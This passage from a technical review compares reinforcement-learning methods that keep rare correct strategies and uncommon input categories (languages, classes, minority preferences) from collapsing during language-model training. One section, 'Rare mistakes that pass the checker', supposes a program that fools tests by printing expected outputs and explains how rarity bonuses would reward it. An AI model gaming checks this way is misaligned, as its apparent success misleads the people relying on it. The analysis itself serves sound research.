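| Unlikeliness reward | +0.53 to +0.75 | +1.03 | −1.19 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | +2.29 | −0.76 |

Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*. A second language model, the judge, sorts the rollouts into clusters by strategy, and the advantage becomes

advantage = z / f^α

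where z is the ordinary GRPO advantage, f is the number of rollouts in the same cluster, and α is between 0 and 1. The table uses α = 1. The four filtering programs then receive 0.72 between them, the same as the single running maximum. This is fitness sharing applied to advantages. The rare program earns no more than it did under GRPO, but the common ones earn less.

The rule also divides the penalties for wrong answers. If the judge put the three crashes in one cluster, each would receive −0.40 instead of −1.21. Under the softmax gradient, penalizing one rollout raises the logits of other modes in proportion to their probabilities, so penalties help the common strategy most. If the group's shares match the policy's actual probabilities and the crashes have separate clusters, filtering still becomes more likely relative to the running maximum, at a little over a third of the rate under GRPO.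 If the crashes share a cluster, filtering becomes slightly less likely relative to the running maximum.

The unlikeliness reward, from He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, ranks rollouts by the probability that the policy assigns to them:

reward = R × (1 − β(G − rank)/G)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, G is the group size, and the most probable rollout has rank 0. He and colleagues set β to 0.25. In the table, the filtering programs are the four most probable rollouts, with rewards from 0.75 to 0.84, and the running maximum is the least probable, with a reward of 0.97. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages.

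Inverse probability scaling divides the reward by the outcome's share of the group, p̂:

reward = r / max(p̂, ε)

The small number ε limits the multiplier. A filtering program has a scaled reward of 1/0.5 = 2, and the running-maximum program has a scaled reward of 1/0.125 = 8. The group's mean scaled reward is 2, so the filtering program has an advantage of zero.

Uniqueness-aware learning and inverse probability scaling are niching methods in the strict sense, because similar answers share credit. The unlikeliness reward only flattens probabilities. It compares individual responses, so a filtering program with odd variable names can rank as rare. Longer responses also tend to rank as rarer, whatever their strategy, because each extra token lowers the response's probability.

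The rules also differ when every rollout is correct. In a group of seven filtering programs and one running maximum, GRPO and uniqueness-aware learning give every program zero advantage, and He and colleagues skip such groups. Inverse probability scaling gives the running maximum +2.47 and each filtering program −0.35. It can therefore restore balance after the policy has stopped making mistakes, but it does this by discouraging the more common correct answers.

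### Inverse probability scaling in theory and practice

Sinha and colleagues show that with exact probabilities, scaling changes the log-ratio of two outcomes a and b at the rate

(r_a − r_b) − (p_a − p_b) Σ r

where Σ r is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. With filtering at 50% and the running maximum at 5%, the rate is −0.45 × 2 = −0.9, the same as for maximum likelihood training. The policy settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two working programs end with half each.

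Under that target, flawed answers that earn partial credit make a perfect answer less likely. If one perfect answer has a reward of 1 and ten flawed answers have 0.1 each, the trained policy produces the perfect one only half the time. With a hundred such flawed answers, it does so 9% of the time.

In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group. If an outcome appears n times among G rollouts, each of its rewards is multiplied by G/n, so they add up to G times the ordinary reward, whatever n is. But an outcome that does not appear gets no reward, so the vanishing-signal problem remains.

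The limit ε weakens the correction further. With ε at 0.2, every outcome that makes up less than a fifth of the group gets the same multiplier of 5, so the more common of these outcomes again receive more credit in total.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The language model had to propose causal graphs that fit experimental data, three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above, or logical programs that fit observed traits. Sinha and colleagues measured the fraction of valid answers that appeared among the model's samples.

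| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL (aims to match probabilities to rewards) | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large and the figures are averages over five training seeds, but the result for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε that Sinha and colleagues tried. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% and did not improve steadily as groups grew. The lowest, with groups of four, was barely above GRPO. Coverage also does not measure how often a single answer is valid.

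In a drug-design task, the method produced 1,580 different molecules that scored above 0.85 within 10,000 evaluations, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. The two methods use entirely different learning algorithms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling.

In a small grid experiment, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. With GRPO, nearly every rollout went to the first destination, while the policy trained with inverse probability scaling continued to reach both. However, that policy still collapsed onto a few paths to each destination. Similarly, if a mathematics task defined outcomes by final answer, inverse probability scaling would not preserve rare derivations of that answer.

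### Unlikely proofs

He et al. studied formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model trained on example proofs, and sampled 32 attempts per theorem. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved more of 200 held-out theorems than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts, but fewer when the number of attempts was large.

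To find out which proofs training had reinforced, they ranked the proofs for each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the starting model. GRPO had usually raised the probability of the most probable correct proofs, but almost never that of the least probable ones. The pattern reversed when training used the unlikeliness reward and two optimisation passes over each batch.

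The table shows how many of the 9,600 training problems each version solved in 32 attempts. Each problem came up only once, so the policy had not trained on it before attempting it.

| Training | KL penalty | Passes per batch | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
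| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

Most of the improvement came without the new reward. GRPO with a stronger KL penalty and a second pass solved 301 more problems than the starting model, and the unlikeliness reward added another 57. He et al. attribute the effect of the second pass to clipping. The first pass can push probable proofs to the clipping limit, so the second pass acts on the others. The extra pass adds about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise takes 190. The stronger penalty alone stopped performance from declining when many attempts were allowed, but it brought no substantial gain over the starting model.

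In a larger run, their model solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems in 128 attempts. The starting model solved 83.1%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which its developers trained with GRPO on other data, solved 87.5%. On the standard miniF2F test, their model solved 50.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 51.2%. These differences are about the size of the reported variation between trials.

He and colleagues say that correctness still decides the direction of each update, but their formula does not guarantee this. In a group of 32 proofs where only the least probable one fails, the mean reward is 0.84 and the most probable proof earns only 0.75. The twelve most probable proofs would receive negative advantages even though they are correct. This may explain why the number of different proofs first fell and then recovered during training. That number counts any two different texts as different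 proofs, so the recovery does not establish that new strategies appeared.

### Strategies according to a judge

Hu and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics, physics and medical cases, using eight rollouts per prompt. The judge was a larger model from the same family. They summarised performance by averaging pass@k over all k up to a limit. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B up to 256 samples were as follows.

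| Training | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
| GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| Uniqueness-aware | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

The method beat GRPO on every task, but it only tied with the starting model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With Qwen3-8B, it also scored slightly higher than two methods designed to maintain exploration. One of these, DAPO, scored 0.201 on Humanity's Last Exam with up to 64 samples, while the method scored 0.217.

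Whether the gains come from preserving strategies depends on how the judge classifies solutions. The judge is instructed to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in sub-steps. But it chooses its own criteria for each group, so it could treat two methods as the same strategy in one group and as different strategies in another. If it mistakenly split the four filtering programs into two pairs because of their style, filtering would receive 1.45 in total, twice as much as the running maximum would. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong clusters may distort the signal.

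They also compared the models' solutions with human ones. For 20 difficult AIME problems, they collected human solutions, grouped those with the same central idea, and checked which ideas appeared among each model's correct answers in 32 samples. The trained model covered more ideas than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, its correct answers covered all five ideas, while the starting model's covered two.

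This is better evidence of real strategies than pass@k, but it is limited. The comparison was with the untrained model, so training with GRPO might have produced some of the same improvement. A model that is correct more often also has more chances to cover each idea, even if its mix of strategies has not changed. The exercise tested the policy's answers but not the accuracy of the judge's clusters.

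In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues build diversity into the training objective. They adapt PPO by changing the advantage and using vine sampling, in which several rollouts branch from the same intermediate point. They tested the method on BabyAI and Minigrid, two simulated grid worlds, and on the Algorithmic Creativity tasks. The trained policies reliably solved more configurations of the environments and had substantially higher coverage when they could make several attempts. A diversity objective amounts to niching only if similar answers reduce one another's reward. Results from grid worlds are also weak evidence about whether the method would preserve different mathematical arguments.

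### Replaying one example of each mode

A larger pay-off cannot help a mode that never appears in the group. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this limit by storing correct answers. When training first finds a new mode for a prompt, their method saves one example of it, up to 16 modes per prompt. It then regularly trains on the saved examples with the loss

−(1/k) Σ log π(e) / |e|

where k is the number of saved modes, e is a saved example and |e| is its length in tokens. After the policy has found both working list programs, each has half the weight in this loss, even if one is a hundred times as common. The replay loss has only about a tenth of the weight of one successful rollout, but unlike a rollout's contribution, it doesn't depend on the policy sampling the mode again.

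This is niching through an archive, much like MAP-Elites, with one place for each mode. The method leaves the ordinary rewards and advantages unchanged.

Replay improved both accuracy and variety on ModeBench, whose checking program identifies the mode of each correct answer. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using Dr. GRPO with and without replay, the share of prompts solved within eight attempts was 28 percentage points higher with replay, on average across the five kinds of task. The chance that two correct answers were different was 0.13 higher. For the half-billion-parameter version, the gains were 34 points and 0.29.

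Equal weighting accounts for part of the gain in variety. When modes were weighted instead by how often they appeared in new rollouts, the smallest model produced 0.32 fewer additional modes per prompt in eight answers, with no clear difference in accuracy. Another method, GAPO, changes the reward according to how common each mode is in the current group. Compared with Dr. GRPO, the chance that two correct answers differed was on average 0.23 higher with GAPO and 0.32 higher with replay combined with MaxRL, although GAPO did better on PantryPlan, a meal-planning task. The researchers did not tune the competing methods for this benchmark.

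The retained answers were useful when the task changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers to a prompt, ruled out an option such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the eight were still valid. Policies trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left.

Replay can preserve only the correct answers that sampling finds, which may be very few. The Python tasks in ModeBench have several hundred valid modes on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model from OpenAI, found between one and four of them in 500 attempts. A KL penalty can work better than replay when the starting model already gives varied answers. On PantryPlan, the chance that two correct answers differed was 0.93 with a strong penalty and 0.56 with replay, and accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty. But on algebra tasks, the same penalty reduced the share of prompts solved in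 eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

Evidence from outside the benchmark is more limited. Replay raised the share of correct training rollouts by 1.4 percentage points on programming problems written for human competitions, but the experiment used only eight training problems.

### Changing the target distribution

Distribution matching leaves the pay-off alone and specifies how probability should be divided among the rollouts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add this requirement to GRPO. For a group of rollouts, the target share of rollout i is

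p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

The policy's share, q_i, uses the same formula with the average log-probability per token in place of r_i/α. The extra loss, the mean of (p_i − q_i)², penalises the policy for giving one correct rollout a much lower average log-probability per token than another.

With α = 1, each working program in the group of eight has a target probability of 16.4%, and each crashing program has 6.0%. The filtering programs therefore have a combined target of 66%, four times that of the running maximum, and the crashing programs together have 18%. The rule flattens probabilities among individual rollouts, but it doesn't take strategies into account, so it preserves the imbalance between them.

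Li and colleagues claim that a perfect match makes the policy sample each response in proportion to exp(r/α). This does not follow, because they match the average log-probability per token. Two correct responses of 100 and 200 tokens can both average −0.2 and fit the target exactly, yet the shorter one would be e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as probable.

The experiments by Li and colleagues provide clearer evidence of better answers than of greater variety. On visual versions of ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, distribution matching reached 43.1% of the quality of a reference solver, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. On text versions, the figures were 43.9% and 40.1%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. A policy could achieve all these gains by repeating one good solution to each problem. The distribution-matching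 policy also had lower entropy than the GRPO policy, which Li and colleagues interpret as structured diversity. Without a count of different solutions, the lower entropy could equally mean that the policy had become more repetitive.

### Rare mistakes that pass the checker

A rule that rewards rarity gives the same bonus to an unusual solution and an unusual way of fooling the checker. Suppose the running-maximum program were replaced by one that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs. Uniqueness-aware learning would give it an advantage of 0.72, four times that of each genuine solution. Under inverse probability scaling, it would settle at half of all rollouts if the method treated it as a separate outcome. Under GRPO, the same program would tend to become rarer relative to filtering, so favouring common answers can incidentally help when the rare answers are faulty.

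Replay could make such a mistake persist, because the method never removes a saved example. Sinha and colleagues warn that preserving diversity can also preserve undesirable modes if training rewards them. d'Aliberti and colleagues note that a distinct answer may be risky or costly even if it passes the check.

The strongest experiments largely avoid this danger. Lean checks whole proofs, and ModeBench checks answers by executing them or testing every constraint. Mathematics experiments that check only the final answer are more exposed, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. A judge that groups solutions by method could put such reasoning in its own cluster, where it would keep full credit.

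### The cost to single answers

Some ways of balancing correct modes can reduce accuracy, although balancing itself does not. In the group of eight programs, uniqueness-aware learning cuts the total positive advantage from 3.62 to 1.45, which weakens the push towards correct answers in general.

He et al. report a minor loss in performance when the model gets one or two attempts. Hu et al. report no loss in pass@1, but their averages can't confirm this because pass@1 makes up only about 0.2% of an average over 256 values of k.

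Replay raised single-sample accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems. In the table, accuracy is the average over 32 samples, and the last four columns give the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Dr. GRPO | Accuracy, with replay | Solved, starting model | Solved, Dr. GRPO | Solved, with replay | Solved, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.0% | 53.7% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
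| AMC 2023 | 26.1% | 33.9% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7% | 8.1% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 16.7% |

These gains cannot come from balancing strategies, because the checker evaluates only the final answer and the method therefore saved just one example per problem. Repeated training on successful solutions is the more likely cause. MaxRL, which gives more weight to successes on prompts where they are rare, achieved much of the same gain on the two easier benchmarks without replay, and adding replay to it made little difference.

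### When one score is enough

The results on ModeBench and HypoSpace show that rare modes can be preserved without a reward vector when a program can check correctness. In addition to the score, these methods need a label that groups answers of the same kind. The label can come from the checker, the final outcome or a judge, and it doesn't have to rank the modes. VPO uses a reward vector, but when two strategies pass the same tests, it does nothing to preserve both.

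A label for each answer cannot replace its reward vector when the aim is to keep specialists. Suppose a group contains seven generalists with the vector [0.6,0.6,0.6] and one specialist with [1,0,0], and the reward is the average of the components. The specialist has a GRPO advantage of −2.47, and uniqueness-aware learning does not reduce this penalty because the specialist is alone in its cluster. Inverse probability scaling would keep the specialist at about 36% of rollouts, but it would give the same share to an answer that scored 0.33 on every component, even though the generalist scores higher on all three.

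## Evidence on uncommon categories of input

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward over all training prompts, so each category of input counts in proportion to how often it appears. This is true even when each response has only one reward. Most of the evidence concerns only uncommon categories, but in work on languages and human preferences, an uncommon category can also lose a rare mode.

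### Frequency as a weight

If category c makes up a fraction f_c of the prompts and the policy earns an average reward of J_c on it, the overall average is

J = Σ_c f_c J_c

This is a weighted sum like the one that combines reward components, except that the weights are category frequencies. A developer who trains on whatever prompts are available therefore lets the mix of prompts determine the weights.

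Suppose one policy answers 80% of common prompts and 20% of rare prompts correctly, while another answers 79% of common prompts and 80% of rare prompts correctly. If the rare category makes up 1% of prompts, the first policy has the higher average, 79.4% compared with 79.0%. The second would have the higher average only if the rare category made up more than about 1.6% of prompts.

Two categories of input do not have to compete, unlike two specialist answers to one prompt. A policy that can recognise the category and has enough capacity could answer 80% of both correctly, and that policy would be best under any positive weights. The frequency of each category would then affect only how fast it improves. Frequency also affects the final result when shared parameters force a compromise, when training stops early, or when the input does not reveal its category.

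Uneven category frequencies also cause problems in training that uses no reward. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) studies this in models that learn to label images through supervised training on correct examples. Poor results on a rare category after reinforcement learning are therefore not in themselves evidence that the reward caused them.

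Frequency may also explain part of the small model's drop in macro-F1 on medical coding, because a rare code could affect the reward only on the few notes that needed it or were wrongly assigned it.

### What a 1% category contributes

Suppose each training step uses 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, and the reward is pass-or-fail. Under GRPO, a group is informative only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each rollout succeeds with probability s, the chance of an informative group is

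1 − s^8 − (1 − s)^8

With 128 prompts per step, a category that makes up 1% of the prompts supplies 1.28 per step on average. If its success rate is 5%, about 34% of its groups are informative, or 0.43 per step. The remaining prompts, with a success rate of 50%, supply about 126 informative groups per step. Frequency accounts for a factor of 99 in this gap and difficulty for a factor of about 3. Giving each category 64 prompts per step removes only the difference in frequency, so the rare category would supply about 22 informative groups and the common one about 64.

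GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, but this only partly offsets the difficulty of learning from rare successes. For a group of 16, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) puts the advantage of a lone success at 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when half the group succeeds. Those eight correct rollouts have a combined advantage of 8, about twice that of the lone success. A lone success may also be luck, especially in classification, where a guess between two labels is often right. The same paper calls the part of the signal that does not come from reasoning the "spurious advantage".

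Developers can respond to the imbalance by rebalancing the data, giving a category its own reward, or training to improve whichever group is doing worst. Rebalancing changes how many prompts a category has in each batch or how much each of those prompts counts. The table shows several rules applied to the example.

| Rule | Rare category's weight in the objective | Informative groups per step, rare | Informative groups per step, common |
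|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1% | 0.43 | 126 |
| Equal batches | 50% | 22 | 64 |
| Ordinary sampling, rewards divided by category frequency | 50% | 0.43 | 126 |
| Strict worst-group training, while the rare category is worst | 100% | 43 | 0 |

Equal batches and scaled rewards have the same objective, but scaling produces much noisier updates. With scaling, about 65% of steps would contain no informative group from the rare category, and the others would contain one or two with about 99 times the usual weight. Equal batches avoid this noise by repeating rare prompts. If the training set had 10,000 prompts, 200 steps would use each rare prompt about 128 times and each common prompt about 1.3 times, so the policy might memorise the rare ones.

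A category-specific reward changes what counts as a good answer to inputs in that category, without changing how often they appear. It is useful when the overall reward measures the wrong thing for a category, for example when it fails to penalise an English answer to a Thai question.

### Balanced batches in text classification

The most direct evidence on balanced batches is in Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason about a long document and then label it, with a reward of +1 for the correct label and −1 for any other. They had already trained the model on a larger model's explanations, repeating examples of the smaller classes until all classes were the same size.

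Their method, Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO), builds each batch of 16 documents as follows:

1. Give each class an equal quota: eight documents each for two classes, or six, five and five for three.
2. Draw six times as many candidates as the quota from each class, and sample eight rollouts for each candidate.
3. Discard the groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and fill each quota from the groups that remain.
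4. If a class still has too few, fill its quota with random documents from that class.

Filtering matters because most documents give no signal. When reinforcement learning began, only 19% to 29% of groups were informative, depending on the dataset. If filtering came first and ignored class, the batch would contain more documents from classes that were common or produced mixed results.

The three datasets involve deciding whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement (ContractNLI), predicting from reviews whether a conference accepted a paper (ICLR Review), and predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital (MIMIC). The last four rows of the table give macro-F1.

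| | ContractNLI | ICLR Review | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of smallest class | 11% | 37% | 22% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Without class balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Without filtering | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

On MIMIC, training without class balancing made the model worse. It predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted. Even if all of those predictions had been correct, the model would have found only 27% of the readmissions.

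Class frequency alone does not explain the collapse. The smallest ContractNLI class is half as common as readmission, yet the model did slightly better there without balancing. A likely reason is that the text of a contract usually determines the correct label, whereas a discharge summary leaves it uncertain whether the patient will be readmitted. If 30% of patients with a certain kind of summary are readmitted, predicting "not readmitted" for all of them earns the most reward at natural frequencies. Balanced batches contain more readmitted patients, so about 60% of these summaries would be labelled "readmitted", and that would become the best prediction.

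Balancing the MIMIC classes generally makes the training objective favour predicting readmission whenever the true chance exceeds 22%, instead of 50%. That threshold also gives the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. Balancing therefore brings the training objective closer to measures that count classes equally, but it would produce more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed readmission is compared with a false alarm.

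This kind of collapse can be hard to reverse because the signal from a rare mode, here the rare label, vanishes. If the policy predicts readmission in only 2% of rollouts for a patient who was readmitted, 85% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct prediction.

BD-GRPO reached its best balanced accuracy three to five times faster than a version that balanced the classes but did not filter groups. The speedup therefore comes from choosing informative groups, although the two versions' different clipping limits may account for part of it. The comparison does not show that balancing speeds up training.

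Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran each configuration once. The improvement from reinforcement learning was statistically significant on ContractNLI and MIMIC but not on ICLR Review, where it was 0.004. The same model trained to output labels without reasoning had macro-F1 scores of 0.847, 0.825 and 0.630, close to those of BD-GRPO. The drop on MIMIC is large enough to support balancing for that dataset, but the results on the other two give little reason to use it.

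### Domains with few prompts

A shortage of prompts can have a much smaller effect when the domain is easy to recognise. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 prompts covering mathematics, open questions (Natural Questions), multi-step reasoning (ARC) and film-review classification (IMDB). One mixture divided the prompts evenly among the four domains. In each of the others, one domain supplied 75% of the prompts and the rest about 8.3% each. The table shows accuracy by the tested domain's share of the training prompts. Results for the 8.3% share are averaged over the three mixtures in which that domain was uncommon.

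| Test | 8.3% of prompts | 25% of prompts | 75% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.7% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.1% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| MATH | 23.1% | 23.8% | 24.4% |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| ARC | 46.2% | 47.4% | 48.3% |

Accuracy rose with a domain's share on every test, but a ninefold difference in the number of prompts changed it by only 1 to 3 percentage points. All the mixtures improved the model's average accuracy. The uncommon domains therefore improved less than they could have, and there is no sign of a collapse like the one on MIMIC. However, each uncommon domain had more than 300 prompts (8.3% of 4,000), so the experiment provides little evidence about categories with only a few prompts.

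The DISCO method multiplies each reward by log(1 + 1/f_c), where f_c is the domain's share of prompts. The weight is 2.57 for a domain with 8.3% of prompts and 0.85 for one with 75%, so the common domain still has about three times the total weight of the rare one. DISCO must omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel any weight shared by all the rollouts for a prompt. DISCO also adjusts for difficulty by dividing each reward by the group's success rate, much as MaxRL does.

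The domain weights alone contributed little. The next table gives accuracy averaged over all tests and all four uneven mixtures. Dr. GRPO is the fairer baseline for the domain weights because it also doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.2% | 65.0% | 26.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 47.1% | 64.9% | 26.0% |
| Domain weights only | 45.9% | 65.0% | 27.0% |
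| Difficulty weights only | 46.1% | 64.7% | 27.9% |
| Both (DISCO) | 47.8% | 64.9% | 27.9% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also tried weights of 1/f_c and the square of the logarithmic weight. Both rules give an uncommon domain about nine times the weight of the common one in these mixtures, yet their results for Llama differed by up to 5 points. The rules differ in the overall size of the rewards, so the gap must come from that or from variation between runs.

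DISCO's strongest results came from Qwen3-0.6B. When Natural Questions supplied most of the prompts, DISCO reached 82.6% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 57.9% for GRPO, and 35.7% on MATH, compared with 22.3%. DISCO sometimes did worse than GRPO on the common domain. When most prompts were mathematical, it scored about 4 points lower on GSM8K and 2 points lower on MATH.

### Uncommon languages

Reinforcement learning can improve answers to questions in many languages while moving the reasoning into English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that GRPO pushed every model tested towards the language that dominated its original training data. The drift was minimal in Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean, and severe in Thai and Ukrainian. Harder problems increased the drift, and one model whose reasoning language was stable on GSM8K switched to its dominant language when training included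 more difficult questions.

This loss involves two kinds of rarity. Thai prompts are an uncommon category of input, and reasoning in Thai can become rare within that category. If English reasoning reaches the right answer more often, a reward for correctness favours it on Thai prompts. Adding more Thai prompts would then not necessarily restore Thai reasoning, and could even reinforce English reasoning further.

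A reward for using the right language addresses the problem directly, but it can reduce accuracy. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, the countermeasures prevented only part of the drift and reversed much of GRPO's accuracy gains.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, used a stricter rule. A response scores −1 if its format is wrong or if any part of its reasoning or answer is in the wrong language. Otherwise, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores between 1 and 2, depending on how closely its intermediate results match the model's own English reasoning. On a Thai question, a correct answer reasoned in English therefore scores lower than a wrong answer reasoned in Thai.

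This reward could not have worked from the original model alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model stayed in the prompt's language in 91% of responses to English questions, but in only 0.54% of responses to Thai questions and 0.25% of responses to Korean ones. A group of eight responses to a Korean question would include a fully Korean one about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on about 20,000 correct responses in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They then applied GRPO to 3,000 questions per language that the model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts.

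The final models almost always kept to the prompt's language and became more accurate on two multilingual mathematics benchmarks, so keeping to an uncommon language need not reduce accuracy. The procedure combined supervised examples, a special reward and equal amounts of data, and the result does not show how much each contributed.

Training in one language often helps in others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compares models each trained on one of eleven languages. Training in the test language usually worked best, but transfer was strong, and English was often not the best language to transfer from. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali helped Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Swahili and Telugu gained less from other languages and more from their own data. A low share of prompts may therefore most harm the languages that benefit least from transfer.

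A language reward may also fail to protect languages that are missing from training. *GRPO Beyond English* trained models to reason in the prompt's language. They did so in the languages they had seen in training, but when prompted in other languages they sometimes switched to a training language. Zhang and colleagues found that their models generalised better to languages from the same or similar families as the training languages.

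### Minority preferences

People with unusual preferences can form an uncommon category that cannot be identified from the prompt. Developers often train one reward model on comparisons by many people, then train the policy to maximise the reward model's score. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, and illustrates how a model trained on one can serve the majority while ignoring the minority.

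Suppose 80% of people prefer a short answer to a certain question and 20% prefer a detailed one. The standard statistical model of such comparisons gives the short answer a reward higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the starting policy writes both equally often, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β writes the short answer 4^(1/β) times as often as the detailed one. That ratio is 4 when β is 1, which matches the population, but about a million when β is 0.1. The detailed answer becomes a rare mode because the reward model has averaged two groups of people.

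With a separate reward for each group, training can maximise the lower of the groups' average rewards, which is called a max-min objective. If each group's reward is 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other, the best policy under this objective writes each answer half the time. This raises the minority's average from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the majority's from 1 to 0.5, so the share of people who receive the answer they prefer falls from 80% to 50%.

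A policy could satisfy everyone if it had information about which group was asking, or if it offered both answers and let the user choose. VPO and ROSA train for something close to the second option, if each group's reward is treated as a component or possible reward function. Their experiments did not use real groups' preferences.

An untested proposal extends the idea of recognising the group to models that train on several objectives in turn. If the model can easily distinguish the training regimes and the skills for one interfere with those for another, it should develop a separate policy for each and switch between them. If the skills carry over, a single mechanism should serve every regime. If they conflict and the regimes look alike, each stage of training should partly overwrite the last. An uncommon category with an obvious marker could therefore keep its own behaviour. The Alice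 and Bob experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently according to a label, but the model was trained directly to do so. In the Maze experiment, the policy ignored the weights stated in its prompt. A proper test would vary how recognisable the regimes are and measure the conflict between them before training, since otherwise the proposal could fit either result.

### Training for the worst group

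A max-min objective can also protect tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, Zebra logic puzzles, and pattern-completion problems from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (a different benchmark from the ARC questions used with DISCO). Under ordinary GRPO, the model improved quickly on Countdown but lagged on the other tasks.

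Strict worst-task training overcorrected by moving almost all the weight to whichever task had the lowest reward. Countdown received almost none after the early steps. A category that cannot improve would cause a more serious problem, because it could remain the worst and keep almost all the weight indefinitely. Hospital readmission might be such a category, since even BD-GRPO reached a balanced accuracy of only 64%.

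Ramesh and colleagues therefore set each task's weight using both its reward and its recent improvement. Their method, MT-GRPO, adds weight to a task when the quantity

improvement + λ × reward

is below the weighted average for all tasks. A large λ emphasises the task with the lowest reward, and a small λ favours tasks that are improving slowly. The method measures rewards directly because the GRPO objective can be zero both when every answer is correct and when every answer is wrong, so it cannot identify the worst task.

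Changing the weights is not enough if one task produces fewer informative groups. Like BD-GRPO, MT-GRPO sets each task's share after removing the uninformative groups. It draws extra prompts from each task in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), up to a limit, where ρ is the fraction of that task's groups that were uninformative. In the earlier example, the rare category would need about 190 prompts to supply 64 informative groups, and the common one about 65. Together, they would require about twice as many rollouts as 128 unfiltered prompts.

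On nine tasks, made from three difficulty levels of each puzzle type, MT-GRPO with the highest λ raised worst-task accuracy by 16 percentage points over GRPO and 6 points over DAPO, which also filters uninformative groups. But raising λ lowered average accuracy. At small values of λ, accuracy improved on the hard tasks at the expense of the easy ones. With a seven-billion-parameter model tested on mathematics, science and pattern completion, MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 12.6 points higher than DAPO's.

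These tasks were hard but not uncommon, since each had the same number of training prompts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also groups prompts by difficulty. In principle, a worst-group objective does not depend on how common each group is, but applying it to an uncommon category would mean estimating performance from few prompts and training on them repeatedly. Neither set of experiments tests how well this would work.

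### Summed and vector rewards on the same data

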